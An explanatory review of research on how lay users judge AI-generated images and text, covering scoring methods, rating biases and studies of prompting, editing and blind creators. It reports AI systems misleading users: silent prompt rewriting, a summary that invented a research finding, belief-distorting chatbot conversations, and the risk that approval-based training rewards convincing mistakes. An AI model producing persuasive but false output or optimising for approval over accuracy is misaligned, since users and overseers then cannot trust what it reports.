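# How Well Non-Expert Users Judge Whether AI Output Meets Their Goals

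## What it means to judge an output, and how the judgement is scored

People now use ordinary language to ask AI systems for pictures, written answers, software, plans and instructions, and the output usually looks finished. Many of these people could not have made it themselves, which is often why they asked, but they still have to decide whether to use it. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology, medicine and machine learning study how often that decision is right. Their studies share a basic design, in which a person accepts, rejects or corrects an output and the researchers compare this verdict with an independent standard. The design is older than generative AI, and psychologists have long used it to study radiologists looking for tumours and airport staff looking for weapons in luggage.

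The result of any such study depends heavily on what the researchers count as a good output and how they score users' judgements.

### Lay users and kinds of output

A lay user is a person without professional training in the task they ask the AI to do. The term is relative to the task, so even a programmer is a lay user when asking for a diet for kidney disease.

An output is directly inspectable when a person can mostly judge its fit to the goal by looking at it, as with an illustration for a birthday card. A procedural output, such as code, a travel plan or a knitting pattern, serves its goal only when someone or something runs or follows it. That running or following is called execution, and a computer, a person or an AI agent may do it. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, beyond producing text or images.)

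These are the ends of a scale. A botanical drawing can look lovely but have the wrong number of petals, which only a botanist would notice. An app is procedural, yet its owner can immediately open it and press the buttons. That will expose a broken button but probably not a password file that strangers can read. The broken button is a visible failure, a flaw that produces a clear signal, such as an error message or a failed check. The exposed password file is a silent defect, a flaw that shows no sign in the output or in the checks that come with it.

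Users can't always check an output they can see. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which sets out a method for finding possible harms before an AI product is built, rates ease of error detection on a separate scale. Errors are hard to detect when noticing them takes expertise, investigation or time, as when a fitness tracker miscounts steps. The wearer can easily read the step count but can't tell that it is wrong without counting the steps themselves.

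*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) divides the user's work into noticing a choice the AI has made and then judging that choice well. Users can miss a choice completely. If a summary of a court file omits the one detail that matters to the judge, nothing in the summary shows the judge that it is missing. Even users who notice a choice may lack the context to evaluate it and rely on assumptions instead.

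### Correct, as instructed, or what the person wanted

An output can be good in at least three senses. It can be correct, meaning true or free of faults by the standards of the field. It can meet the instruction the person typed. Or it can meet the goal the person had when typing it. For example, a host might ask for a vegetarian dinner for six and forget to mention a guest's nut allergy. A cashew curry could be a sound recipe and meet the instruction, but it would not meet the host's goal because that guest couldn't safely eat it.

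Glassman and her co-authors describe a web search in which Glassman wanted to know how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. Google's AI-generated answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for several age brackets over 35, and named a source. The figures matched the source, but that page was about pregnancies through assisted reproduction, where clinics often transfer more than one embryo. It also gave an even higher rate for women under 35, which the answer left out. The figures were accurate and relevant, but the answer misled her. A search about folate in pregnancy went better because two extracted answers differed tenfold. She noticed the discrepancy, opened both pages and found that the higher dose applied only to higher-risk pregnancies. Glassman and her co-authors write that AI choices can be "not right, or not right for them".

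Studies often score one of these questions and report the result as if it answered another. A quiz with an answer key measures whether people end up with correct answers. A shopping task with a required feature measures whether people get what the instruction specified. Neither measures whether the output meets a need that the instruction left out, such as the nut allergy. People also apply different standards for different purposes. Hong (2026) interviewed university students for *When AI Output Becomes "Good Enough"* and found that they were more pragmatic about quick summaries and coding tasks than about research writing, which they were more likely to question and verify. A student who knowingly accepts a rough summary because that is all they need has judged well by their own goal, though a strict marker would record an error.

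### Where the ground truth comes from

Ground truth is the independent standard against which researchers score a person's verdict. They get it in several ways, all of them imperfect.

The cleanest standard for judging an output is a known target, such as an image to reproduce or a requirement to satisfy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recruited 200 people online to shop with the help of a chatbot. Participants received a requirement, for example that a television must have 8K resolution, and could learn about hidden features only through the chatbot. Because the researchers knew every item's features, they could score each participant exactly. A participant got −1 for buying an item that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for buying a suitable item, the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. The weakness of this method is that the researchers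 chose the target, and presumably few of the shoppers cared about 8K television.

Planted flaws are errors that researchers put or leave in an output on purpose, to see whether people find them. The catch rate depends on which flaws they choose. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had falsified. The experts caught 29% of the false ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, so a study can make people look like good or poor judges depending on the size of the errors it plants. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial test of AI skills that is still in development. Its developers instructed a model to state a falsehood about a test-taker's materials, but the model refused and sometimes explained why,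 which gave the trick away. They now insert errors by program after the model has replied, and copy the types of error that other studies find common in machine-written summaries, such as omissions and unsupported additions. The rest of the output may also contain genuine flaws that nobody planted, and a participant's objection to one of those will look like a false alarm.

Studies that use an answer key start with questions whose answers are already settled. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models, in conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot's accuracy on its own did not predict the accuracy of person and chatbot together, which is a good reason to include people in the test. But an answer key works best when a question has one right answer. In open-ended work, markers' criteria tend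 to change as they read, and users also revise what they want after seeing outputs.

Expert review can cover the open-ended cases, but experts make errors. The *EduPanel* experts caught only 44% of the planted errors overall and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Experts also disagree with one another. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preferred, Not Safer* that disagreement in clinical work can reflect real ambiguity in the case or different assumptions about risk, as well as carelessness. So when a lay user and an expert disagree, part of the difference may be due to the expert.

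Executing a procedural output, such as code or a recipe, supplies ground truth only when somebody has stated the expected result in advance and compares the actual result with it. *TinyMonOS* (2026) catalogues the defects that an AI agent introduced while writing an operating system. Forty-five of them showed up only as wrong output, a hang, corrupted data or a wrong picture, with no error message. One faulty multiplication went unnoticed because the code that wrote data and the code that read it back both computed the same wrong position, so the two errors cancelled. A lay user may not know what result to expect, and one successful run covers only the case that the user tried.

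The remaining option is the user's own later verdict, which has the great advantage that nobody else knows the goal as well. In the shopping study, participants rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. For the chatbot trained on ratings given immediately after a conversation, average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5, and the regret rate, based on buyers' choices to keep or return the item, was 0.64. For the chatbot trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account, satisfaction barely changed (3.69 to 3.71) and the regret rate was 0.23.

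So a later judgement is more informative than an early one if the user finds out what happened. Outside a laboratory, many users never find out, or never report it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant for signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs or on advice that did not match their values. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs continued to express them, and a person who regrets following advice may not return to the conversation to complain, so the absence of a complaint is poor evidence that an output was good.

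### Assigned goals and people's own goals

When researchers assign the goal, every participant faces the same task and the researchers can define success beforehand. Participants who bring their own goals have real stakes and context, but the researchers lose most or all of their independent standard for judging success.

In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that outputs should be judged against the user's own goals. Large general-purpose models accept almost any input and can return almost any output, so no set of test cases covers everything people will use them for. Much of what counts as correct also depends on the user's context, values and aims. One clinician may want a summary of a patient's history to find chronic conditions, while another may want it to check for risks from a new treatment, and the same summary can serve one and fail the other. Doshi-Velez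 and Glassman therefore argue that testing in advance can show that a system is bad but not that it is good. In their view, the "gold standard" should be evaluation by users while they do work they actually need done, with the risks kept as low as possible, rather than benchmarks or studies with assigned tasks. They make an exception for narrow, repetitive uses, such as summarising clinical notes for a single hospital department, where enough testing could justify confidence.

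The argument is persuasive about whose standard should count, but it does not show that users can tell whether an output meets their standard, and Doshi-Velez and Glassman do not claim that it does. They worry most about omissions. A useless idea in a list is a small annoyance, but a drug interaction missing from a summary can put a patient at risk, and the reader has no way to see that it is missing. They want interfaces that help users find what the system left out. Measuring accuracy at the time of the task still requires an outside check, perhaps an expert who knows what the user wanted, or a record of the goal that the user wrote before seeing the output.

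### Turning verdicts into scores

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the ground truth. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed outputs that the judge accepts as good. When few outputs are flawed, a judge can have high accuracy and still accept most of the flawed ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates how well a judge can tell flawed outputs from good ones and how ready the judge is to reject. Let H be the share of flawed outputs that the judge rejects, and F the share of good outputs that the judge rejects. Then

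d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The underlying picture is that each output arouses some amount of suspicion. Flawed outputs arouse more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and a judge who cannot tell the difference scores 0. The criterion, c, is the point at which suspicion turns into rejection, measured from midway between the curves. A positive c means that the judge needs a good deal of suspicion before rejecting anything. Peh and her co-authors apply the same formulas to the checking of AI work, and warn that a test which scores only the errors caught will reward people who suspect everything.

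A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, and the judge rejects 8 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 good ones. That makes 8 + 76 = 84 right verdicts, an accuracy of 84%, when accepting everything unread would have scored 80%. The judge accepted 12 of the 20 flawed outputs, a false acceptance rate of 60%. The judge rejected 40% of the flawed outputs (H = 0.40) and 5% of the good ones (F = 0.05), so d' is −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.39, which indicates some ability to detect flaws, and c is about 0.95, which indicates that the judge is very lenient.

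Now keep this judge's H and F fixed and change only how many outputs are flawed:

| Share of outputs flawed | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Flawed share of what the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 39% |
| 20% | 84% | 80% | 14% |
| 5% | 92% | 95% | 3% |

An accuracy figure means little without knowing the share of outputs that are flawed. The false acceptance rate is 60% in every row, yet accuracy rises as flaws become rarer, even though the judge has not improved. When fewer than about one output in nine is flawed, the judge is less accurate than someone who approves everything.

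Leniency can be reasonable. At one flawed output in five, 84% is close to the best accuracy that a d' of 1.39 allows. Moving the criterion to 0 would cut the false acceptance rate from 60% to 24%, but the judge would also reject 24% of the good outputs, and accuracy would fall to 76%. The better criterion depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Peh and colleagues' rule is that the judge should reject an output when the ratio of the evidence's likelihood given a flawed output to its likelihood given a good one exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the number of good outputs per flawed one, multiplied by the harm of a wrong rejection relative to that of a missed flaw. In the example, the threshold is 4 if both mistakes are equally harmful. If a missed flaw is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.4, and the same judge should reject about 91% of the flawed outputs, even though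 this means rejecting nearly half of the good ones.

Real judges' H and F can change with how common the targets are. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an early experiment on visual search found that people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis covering 29 publications, describe a consistent finding that the criterion shifts while sensitivity stays much the same. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as AI systems improve, their remaining errors become rarer and easier to miss, so verification may take more effort. This argument rests on analogy, not on measurements of AI outputs. The analogy may also fail for lay users of AI, who often get little feedback on their accuracy, because in several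 of the tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people received such feedback. Still, a study in which half of the outputs contain a planted flaw may well overstate how often its participants would catch flaws that are rarer.

The *EduPanel* experts' overall rates of 44% and 10% give a d' of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so the experts were lenient too. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), training raised analysts' d' by 0.36, with no significant shift in c. If training had shifted only c, the analysts would have answered "AI" more often without getting better at telling the images apart. A participant who catches every flaw has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. This happens often when a test has few flaws. A common remedy adds half a hit to the count and one to the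 number of flaws, so three catches out of three become 3.5 out of 4.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often the person is right. Someone who is 90% sure of each of twenty verdicts should be right about eighteen times. Calibration is separate from skill, since a person who guesses and reports being 50% sure can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Confidence can also change during a task, so it matters when researchers ask about it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people stated their confidence before and after a task, and it rose more among those who had received AI advice. That alone does not show overconfidence, since the advice may have improved their work. To show poor calibration, researchers must compare confidence with ground truth. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did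 this in *Looks Fine to Me* and found that people were highly confident while missing silent defects in an agent's code.

### Why ratings and votes do not measure accuracy

AI companies and researchers collect large numbers of satisfaction ratings and pairwise votes, in which a user sees two answers and picks the one they prefer. These don't show how well users judge answers, because a user can prefer one answer when both are flawed, and a rating records only how content the user is. Computing H, F or a false acceptance rate requires a ground truth for each answer and the user's verdict on it.

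In practice, users' satisfaction can be unrelated to their results. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and actual benefit for the chatbot trained on such ratings. Its users gave it 3.74 out of 5, while their average utility was slightly below zero. *Who's in Charge?* reports that Claude users gave a thumbs-up at above the usual rate to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, and to those in which they had visibly adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below the usual rate where people had acted on the advice and often regretted it. The harm that ratings pick up is therefore mainly harm the user has noticed.

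Votes have a similar limit. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of over 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web, explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. On a sample of 100 votes, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *SciArena* (2025) reports that the Search Arena voters favoured answers with more citations whether or not the citations supported the claims.

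Other features of presentation are also associated with winning. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from a French government site where people compare models on their own prompts. Each standard deviation increase in the use of bold type was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and each standard deviation increase in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds. This does not prove that style misleads voters, because a well-laid-out answer may also be a better one. Adjusting the ranking for presentation and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured capability any better.

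Expert votes are not a reliable measure of accuracy either. Elhassan and colleagues gathered 26,804 votes from more than 700 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The clinicians' most preferred model received failing marks for harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with about 7% for one of the least preferred models. These figures cannot be used to rank the models' safety, because the models answered different mixes of cases. But within the paired comparisons, surface features such as length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' votes than their own scores for accuracy and harmlessness did.

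## Images made to match a target or an idea

Pictures should be among the easiest AI outputs for lay users to judge. Users can see the whole result at once, need no training to notice that the dog they asked for is missing, and can try again within seconds. Judging is easiest when the target picture already exists and is shown next to the generated one, because users don't have to remember the goal and it can't change.

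### Copying a picture that stays in view

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment, meaning that they fixed its hypotheses and analyses in advance. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online and gave each of them one of 15 target pictures to reproduce, drawn from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. The experiment used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, which newer image models have long since replaced.

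The screen looked like ChatGPT, with the target on the right and a scrolling history of the participant's prompts and images on the left. The model had no memory, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture, and participants knew this. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who finished earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The researchers dropped people who submitted too few prompts, kept repeating the same one or skipped the final survey, which left 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

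The researchers scored the likeness between the target and each generated picture using CLIP, a neural network trained on images and text together. CLIP converts a picture into a long list of numbers, and pictures with similar content and appearance get similar lists. The score was the cosine of the angle between the two pictures' lists, treated as arrows, so 1 would mean the same direction. Because one prompt produces a different picture each time, the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged their scores. DreamSim, a newer measure that agrees better with human judgements of likeness, gave consistent results.

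The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three set-ups. Some used DALL-E 2. Others used the default DALL-E 3, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before passing it to the image model, usually by adding detail. The rest used DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction not to change the prompt, which greatly reduced the rewriting but did not eliminate it. No participant knew that rewriting was possible.

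With rewriting mostly off, DALL-E 3 users came closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and reused more of their earlier wording. To find out how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the prompts, the researchers later ran both groups' prompts through both models. Let Q(m, p) be the average similarity when model m runs prompts p, and let p2 and p3 be the prompts that DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 users wrote. Then

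Q(3, p3) − Q(2, p2) = [Q(3, p2) − Q(2, p2)] + [Q(3, p3) − Q(3, p2)]

The first bracket, the gain from giving the old prompts to the better model, was 0.0084. The second, the further gain from changing the prompts, was 0.0079. Jahani and colleagues therefore credit about half of the improvement to the model and half to the users. But the split depends on the order of the steps, because the longer prompts were useful mainly to a model that could follow them. When DALL-E 2 ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts, similarity rose by only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the calculation changes the prompts first and the model second, the prompts account for about an eighth of the gain.

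The experiment gives only indirect evidence about judgement. It gives no false acceptance rate, because participants never had to accept or reject a picture, and the software picked out each person's best image for the bonus. But people with no special training in prompting improved by trial and error within a single session, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without noticing where their pictures differed from the target. The benefit from changed prompts did not vary significantly between strong and weak performers. So ordinary users can evidently see much of the difference between a picture and its target when both are in front of them. The experiment can't show which differences they overlooked, because the record would be the same whether a person missed a difference or saw it but couldn't fix it.

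GPT-4's rewriting of prompts erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. The rewrites often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what the participant had asked for, which hurt results in a task that rewarded exact copying. These participants could see that a picture was wrong, but they had no way to tell that GPT-4 had rewritten their prompts.

People who don't know why an image failed tend to guess at the cause. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) observed 17 artists and hobbyists, none of them machine learning experts, using an image tool. Ten had agreed beforehand that they understood how such tools work. But when participants explained how the tools work, five thought the AI searched for online images and combined them, and another five thought it retrieved results from an existing dataset. Several blamed their own wording for disappointing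 pictures, including one who said, "AI has tried its best to answer my instructions". That explanation would often have been wrong in the experiment with hidden rewriting.

The study is small, and the overconfidence it found was about how the tools work, not about whether a picture is good. A person can spot a hand with six fingers without knowing how image generators work. Misunderstanding the tools matters afterwards, when the user has to decide whether to reword the prompt, run it again unchanged or give up on that model.

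### Pictures that exist only in the user's mind

Most people who ask for a picture have an idea, often a vague one, that nobody else can see, rather than a target to copy. Three studies from 2026 each examine a tool that helps people express what they want to see, and they combine assigned targets and users' own ratings in different ways.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*, tested a method called hierarchical relevance feedback, in which the user only clicks "like" or "dislike" on batches of pictures. A vision model labels every picture from a fixed list of features, such as style, composition and brightness. For a feature like "watercolour", the software then computes an odds ratio,

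OR = (A × D) / (B × C)

where A and B are the numbers of liked and disliked pictures that have the feature, and C and D are the numbers of liked and disliked pictures that lack it. Suppose a user likes four pictures, three of them watercolours, and dislikes six, one of them a watercolour. The ratio is (3 × 5) / (1 × 1) = 15, and anything above 1 suggests that the user favours the feature. The method pools these counts over successive rounds, settles broad matters such as style before fine ones such as texture, and writes its next prompts accordingly.

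Fifteen trained volunteers each completed ten cases in which they used the method to reproduce a target picture that stayed on the screen. They stopped when satisfied, after an average of 11.20 rounds, compared with 13.93 for APPO, a rival method in which a language model infers preferences from the whole history of clicks. The final pictures were also closer to the target than those made with APPO, with a CLIP similarity of 0.865 against 0.831.

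The number of rounds alone is a poor measure of judgement, because a careless user who stops early looks efficient. The researchers also capped sessions at 15 rounds and counted unfinished ones as 15, so the rival method's average of 13.93 probably understates how many rounds it would have needed. Wang and colleagues report stopping times and similarity scores separately, so it is unclear whether the people who said they were satisfied had the closest pictures. The same image model had produced the targets, so a near-match was always possible, which is not guaranteed for someone working from their own idea.

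The volunteers also completed sessions without a target, guided by their own taste. The researchers assessed these sessions by the number of rounds and by questionnaires about workload and support for creativity, most of which favoured the new method. But they had told the volunteers to keep their preferences stable throughout, which people who are still working out what they want may not be able to do.

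*Adaptive prompt elicitation*, the second approach, asks the user questions. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" might see a mountain, a backpack, a boot and a trail, and click the one that should be the main element. For each possible question, the software multiplies its uncertainty about the answer by the answer's estimated effect on the picture, then asks the question with the highest product. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, first tested it with simulated users. A language model received a target image or a design brief and answered the questions as a person might. On professional design tasks, similarity to the reference pictures was 12% higher than with the original prompts on one measure and 30% higher on another. These figures measure only closeness to a known target, and no human judged the images in this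 test.

The researchers then recruited 128 people, who chose their own idea within an assigned category such as a logo, a poster or a dream interior. For up to 15 minutes, half typed and revised prompts and half answered the software's questions. The group that answered questions gave 19.8% higher ratings for how well the process and its results fitted their intentions (21.84 against 18.23, out of 28).

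This rating came entirely from the users, and it combined how well the result fit with how well the system helped them give instructions and clarify what they wanted. A person could give a high total to a helpful tool that had made a mediocre picture. Nobody else compared the pictures with the ideas, which would have been difficult anyway because the system's questions helped form the ideas. One participant began with a 21-word description of a large, light bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. Six rounds later the prompt was 160 words long and included pastel murals, pop art and glossy white furniture, all chosen from options on the screen. The participant may already have had these tastes or may have got them from the tool. The difference may not matter to the participant, but a rating given afterwards can't show which happened.

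Users without the tool did notice failures, and complained of wrong numbers of people, ignored constraints and elements that changed from one attempt to the next. One was "about 65 percent satisfied" because the system made the right sort of picture but did not allow the final adjustments. These comments show that people were comparing the output with a fairly definite idea of what they wanted, though the comments cover only the failures they noticed.

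Hegemann, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ToMigo*, came closer to recording the goal independently. ToMigo takes a short brief and some reference images and presents its interpretation as a network of design decisions, such as a playful mood or a cartoon style, with explanations of how they fit together. The user can inspect and change each decision. In the first of two studies, participants submitted a brief and reference images, then listed at least four features the design should have. The researchers withheld this list from the system. Participants later used it to rate two designs, one made with ToMigo and one without, not knowing how either was made.

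Across 280 design ideas, the two kinds of design received nearly equal average overall ratings, 3.98 out of 5 for ToMigo and 4.02 for the comparison. Ratings of single features varied about a third more than the overall ratings, which suggests that people can be fairly happy with a picture that lacks something they wanted. These are still users' own ratings, but listing the wanted features in advance prevents people from forgetting one and makes them look for each in turn. The list can't show whether they judged each feature correctly, and it includes only the features they thought of.

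The lists also show that the briefs were incomplete. About half of the features appeared explicitly in the participant's brief and another 35% were implied, but 16% were unrelated to it, contradicted it or followed from it only weakly. Hegemann and colleagues interpret this as evidence that goals evolve during design. However, participants wrote their lists before they saw any generated picture, so at least part of the explanation must be that people don't put everything they want into their instructions.

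In the second study, 31 people worked on their own designs, and goals did change after people saw results. One participant, using an ordinary chat interface, had wanted a bar on a beach. After seeing the first design, the participant decided that the bar was neither beautiful nor realistic, accepted the system's version and ended up aiming for a relaxing atmosphere. This person may have learned something about their own taste and made a considered choice, or may have simply given in. Scoring the picture against the original goal would treat the change as an error, and a satisfaction rating would treat it as a success, but neither would show which of these had happened.

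### Flaws that people look at and miss

Even a user with a clear and stable goal has to notice where a picture departs from it. Editing makes this harder because a person who asks for one change naturally looks where it should appear and may miss anything the model altered elsewhere.

In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check 783 AI edits from an existing set of pictures and instructions. Three workers, all of whom had passed a qualification test, compared each picture before and after the edit. By majority vote, 8% of the edits were accurate, and another 77% followed the instruction but included something unexpected. The workers also found significant artifacts (unintended distortions) in 38% of the edits and mild ones in another 57%. In one case, the instruction was to turn teardrop-shaped cutouts into stars. The edit produced the stars, but one had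 a tilted edge, and the edit also added an unrequested shadow and a thick grey line.

The workers' descriptions listed six differences per edit on average. This shows that people without specialist training can find many differences when they have both pictures side by side, a question about artifacts and written guidance on answering it. Someone removing a stranger from a holiday photograph usually has little of that help. The study doesn't measure how many flaws all three workers missed, because their own verdicts were the standard. The share of flawed edits is 38% if only significant artifacts count and 95% if mild ones do too. A user who accepts an edit with a faint extra shadow may have made a mistake or may reasonably not care.

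In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) proposes that people notice an edit only if it attracts their eye and they then recognise that something is wrong with it. Psychologists have long known that the second step can fail after the first has succeeded. In an experiment Deng cites, 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the scan, although many had looked straight at it.

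Deng showed 59 people pictures online, some of them altered by AI, and asked whether AI had modified each one. Webcams tracked where they looked. The edits were small (roughly 5–10% of the picture) or large (25–40%), and plausible or implausible. In one bedroom scene, the small edit replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, and the large edit replaced the bed with an ottoman or a surfboard. Automated checks rejected edits with visible rendering faults, so that people would have to notice the strange content instead.

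Viewers looked at the altered area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edited picture (81%). But they apparently judged about half of the edited pictures to be unmodified, since the analysis of response times, which covers only correct verdicts, includes 841 trials. The plausibility of the edit made the clearest difference to their verdicts. An implausible edit multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by about 2.2 and reduced the odds of looking at the altered area but missing the edit by about 45%. It had no detectable effect on whether viewers looked at the altered area.

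Viewers spent about 60% of their viewing time on large edits and 16% on small ones, partly because even an aimless gaze lands more often on a larger area. Deng therefore divided viewing time by the edit's share of the picture and found that small edits attracted more attention for their size than large ones did. Size also had weak effects on the verdicts, but these were not statistically significant after correction for the twelve tests. Only the effects of size on attention and of plausibility on the two measures of recognition remained significant.

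So the evidence for the recognition step, where a toaster on the bed gives an edit away and a cat does not, is stronger than the evidence that size governs attention. The study is also limited by imprecise webcam tracking and a small sample of 59 people. Its statistical model did not account for some pictures being harder than others, although accounting for this barely changed the effects of size on the verdicts. The analysis also leaves out the untouched pictures, so it gives a hit rate, H, but not the false-alarm rate, F, which is also needed to calculate d'.

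Deng's viewers also had a different task from someone checking an edit they had requested. They knew any picture might contain an edit, which should have made them more alert, but unlike most people editing their own photographs, they had no original for comparison. The result applies most directly to unrequested changes. If a model removes a stranger from the background as asked but also swaps one ordinary lamp for another, the owner may look right at the new lamp and notice nothing odd.

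Other flaws are visible, but users notice them only if they read the text, count or add up the numbers. Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models on 3,600 tasks in *ImagenWorld*, with three human raters for each picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, artworks and photorealistic images averaged close to 0.78, while screenshots and information graphics averaged about 0.55. Models produced unreadable text, pie charts whose percentages did not sum to 100, receipts whose totals did not match the items, and legends that did not match the plotted data. A chart with such errors can still look professional, so the user has to check its content to judge it, and a lay user who asked for an attractive chart may never do so.

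Editing scored about 0.1 lower than generation on average. Ratings for following the instruction fell the most, from 0.72 when models made pictures from text to an average of 0.46 in editing tasks. Some failures were obvious. Two of the models replaced the whole picture with a new one in 17% of cases, and others sometimes returned the original unchanged. The systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models.

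The human raters did not always agree. The rank correlation between one rater's scores and the average of the other two was 0.67 for whether the picture followed the instruction, but 0.50 for whether its contents made sense together, for example whether labels pointed to the right parts. People apparently found it easier to agree that a requested object was there than that a diagram was coherent. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues used these ratings as their ground truth for judging models, so the study doesn't show which rater was right when they differed.

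In other cases the flaw isn't in the picture at all, as when an attractive image advertises a craft pattern that nobody could follow.

### Creators who cannot see the picture

Blind people also make pictures, for slides, websites, album covers and family cards, but they have to judge them through a description from another person or a machine. In *GenAssist*, Huh, Peng and Pavel (2023) studied this with early image generators. They first let eight blind and low-vision creators generate pictures and ask the researchers about them. The creators asked 89 questions, 51 of them to check whether a picture had followed the prompt and 34 to compare candidates. Several found this slow and confusing, and one said it was hard to know what to ask.

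GenAssist automated the questions. A language model turned the prompt into a checklist, a vision model answered each question for all four candidate pictures, and the language model summarised the similarities and differences in tables that a screen reader could read aloud. Twelve creators compared this with a simpler interface that gave a short caption and a list of detected objects and let them ask questions. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), they rated GenAssist's descriptions 1.92 for understanding the differences between pictures they had generated, and the simpler interface's 4.33. They rated their satisfaction with the final picture 3.17 with GenAssist and 5.00 with the simpler interface.

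The creators' behaviour is stronger evidence than their ratings. Five of the twelve revised a prompt when using GenAssist, and none did with the simpler interface. One had asked for a woman texting while she cooked, with the food smoking, and learned from the summary that most of the images showed the woman smoking. The creator changed the word to "smoldering" and tried again. Sighted participants with a target in view also noticed mismatches and revised their prompts, but here this began only once the description showed that the images didn't match the request.

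However, the creators' judgement could be no better than the descriptions. In a separate check of 80 pictures, about 93% of GenAssist's answers about whether a picture followed its prompt were correct. It was much worse at reporting faults that image models introduce, such as malformed fingers. It flagged only five of the 80 pictures as faulty and named the right fault in three of those five. Two people who described the same pictures mentioned such faults more often, though still rarely. The study did not compare the creators' final choices with an independent standard, so a satisfied creator might still have chosen a picture with a malformed hand.

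Newer vision models give fuller descriptions, but blind users still depend on them. *ImagenWorld* used a 2025 model as an automated judge. The model agreed well with people about which pictures followed their instructions, but it was more lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling by blind and low-vision makers, notes that blind users still cannot independently confirm what AI-generated visual content shows, and that they sometimes give AI more authority than it deserves. It also cites a system that let blind people explore the layers of an image by touch, which made them more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did.

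Researchers who want blind people's opinions of generated pictures face the same difficulty. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), the team wrote a description of every picture and asked each blind or low-vision participant to bring a sighted partner to discuss what the pictures showed.

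## Written answers that read well but may be wrong

A user can inspect all of a written answer, as with a picture. But its truth usually depends on facts outside the text, such as what a study found or what a law requires, and rereading won't reveal those. Prose therefore falls between directly inspectable and procedural outputs. A lay reader can tell whether an answer is clear, on topic and consistent with itself, but may have no way to tell that a figure in it is invented.

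In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-authored and reading that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups, and had nothing to do with memory. The summary was well written, and the exact percentage made it sound as if someone had checked it. Illingworth noticed the error only because he knew the paper, and writes that he could not have found it from the summary alone.

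A person's good writing is some evidence of care, since someone who is careful with sentences may also have been careful with facts. But a chatbot writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty.

### Models trained on human approval

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve convincing mistakes, this training may reward the model for making its mistakes convincing.

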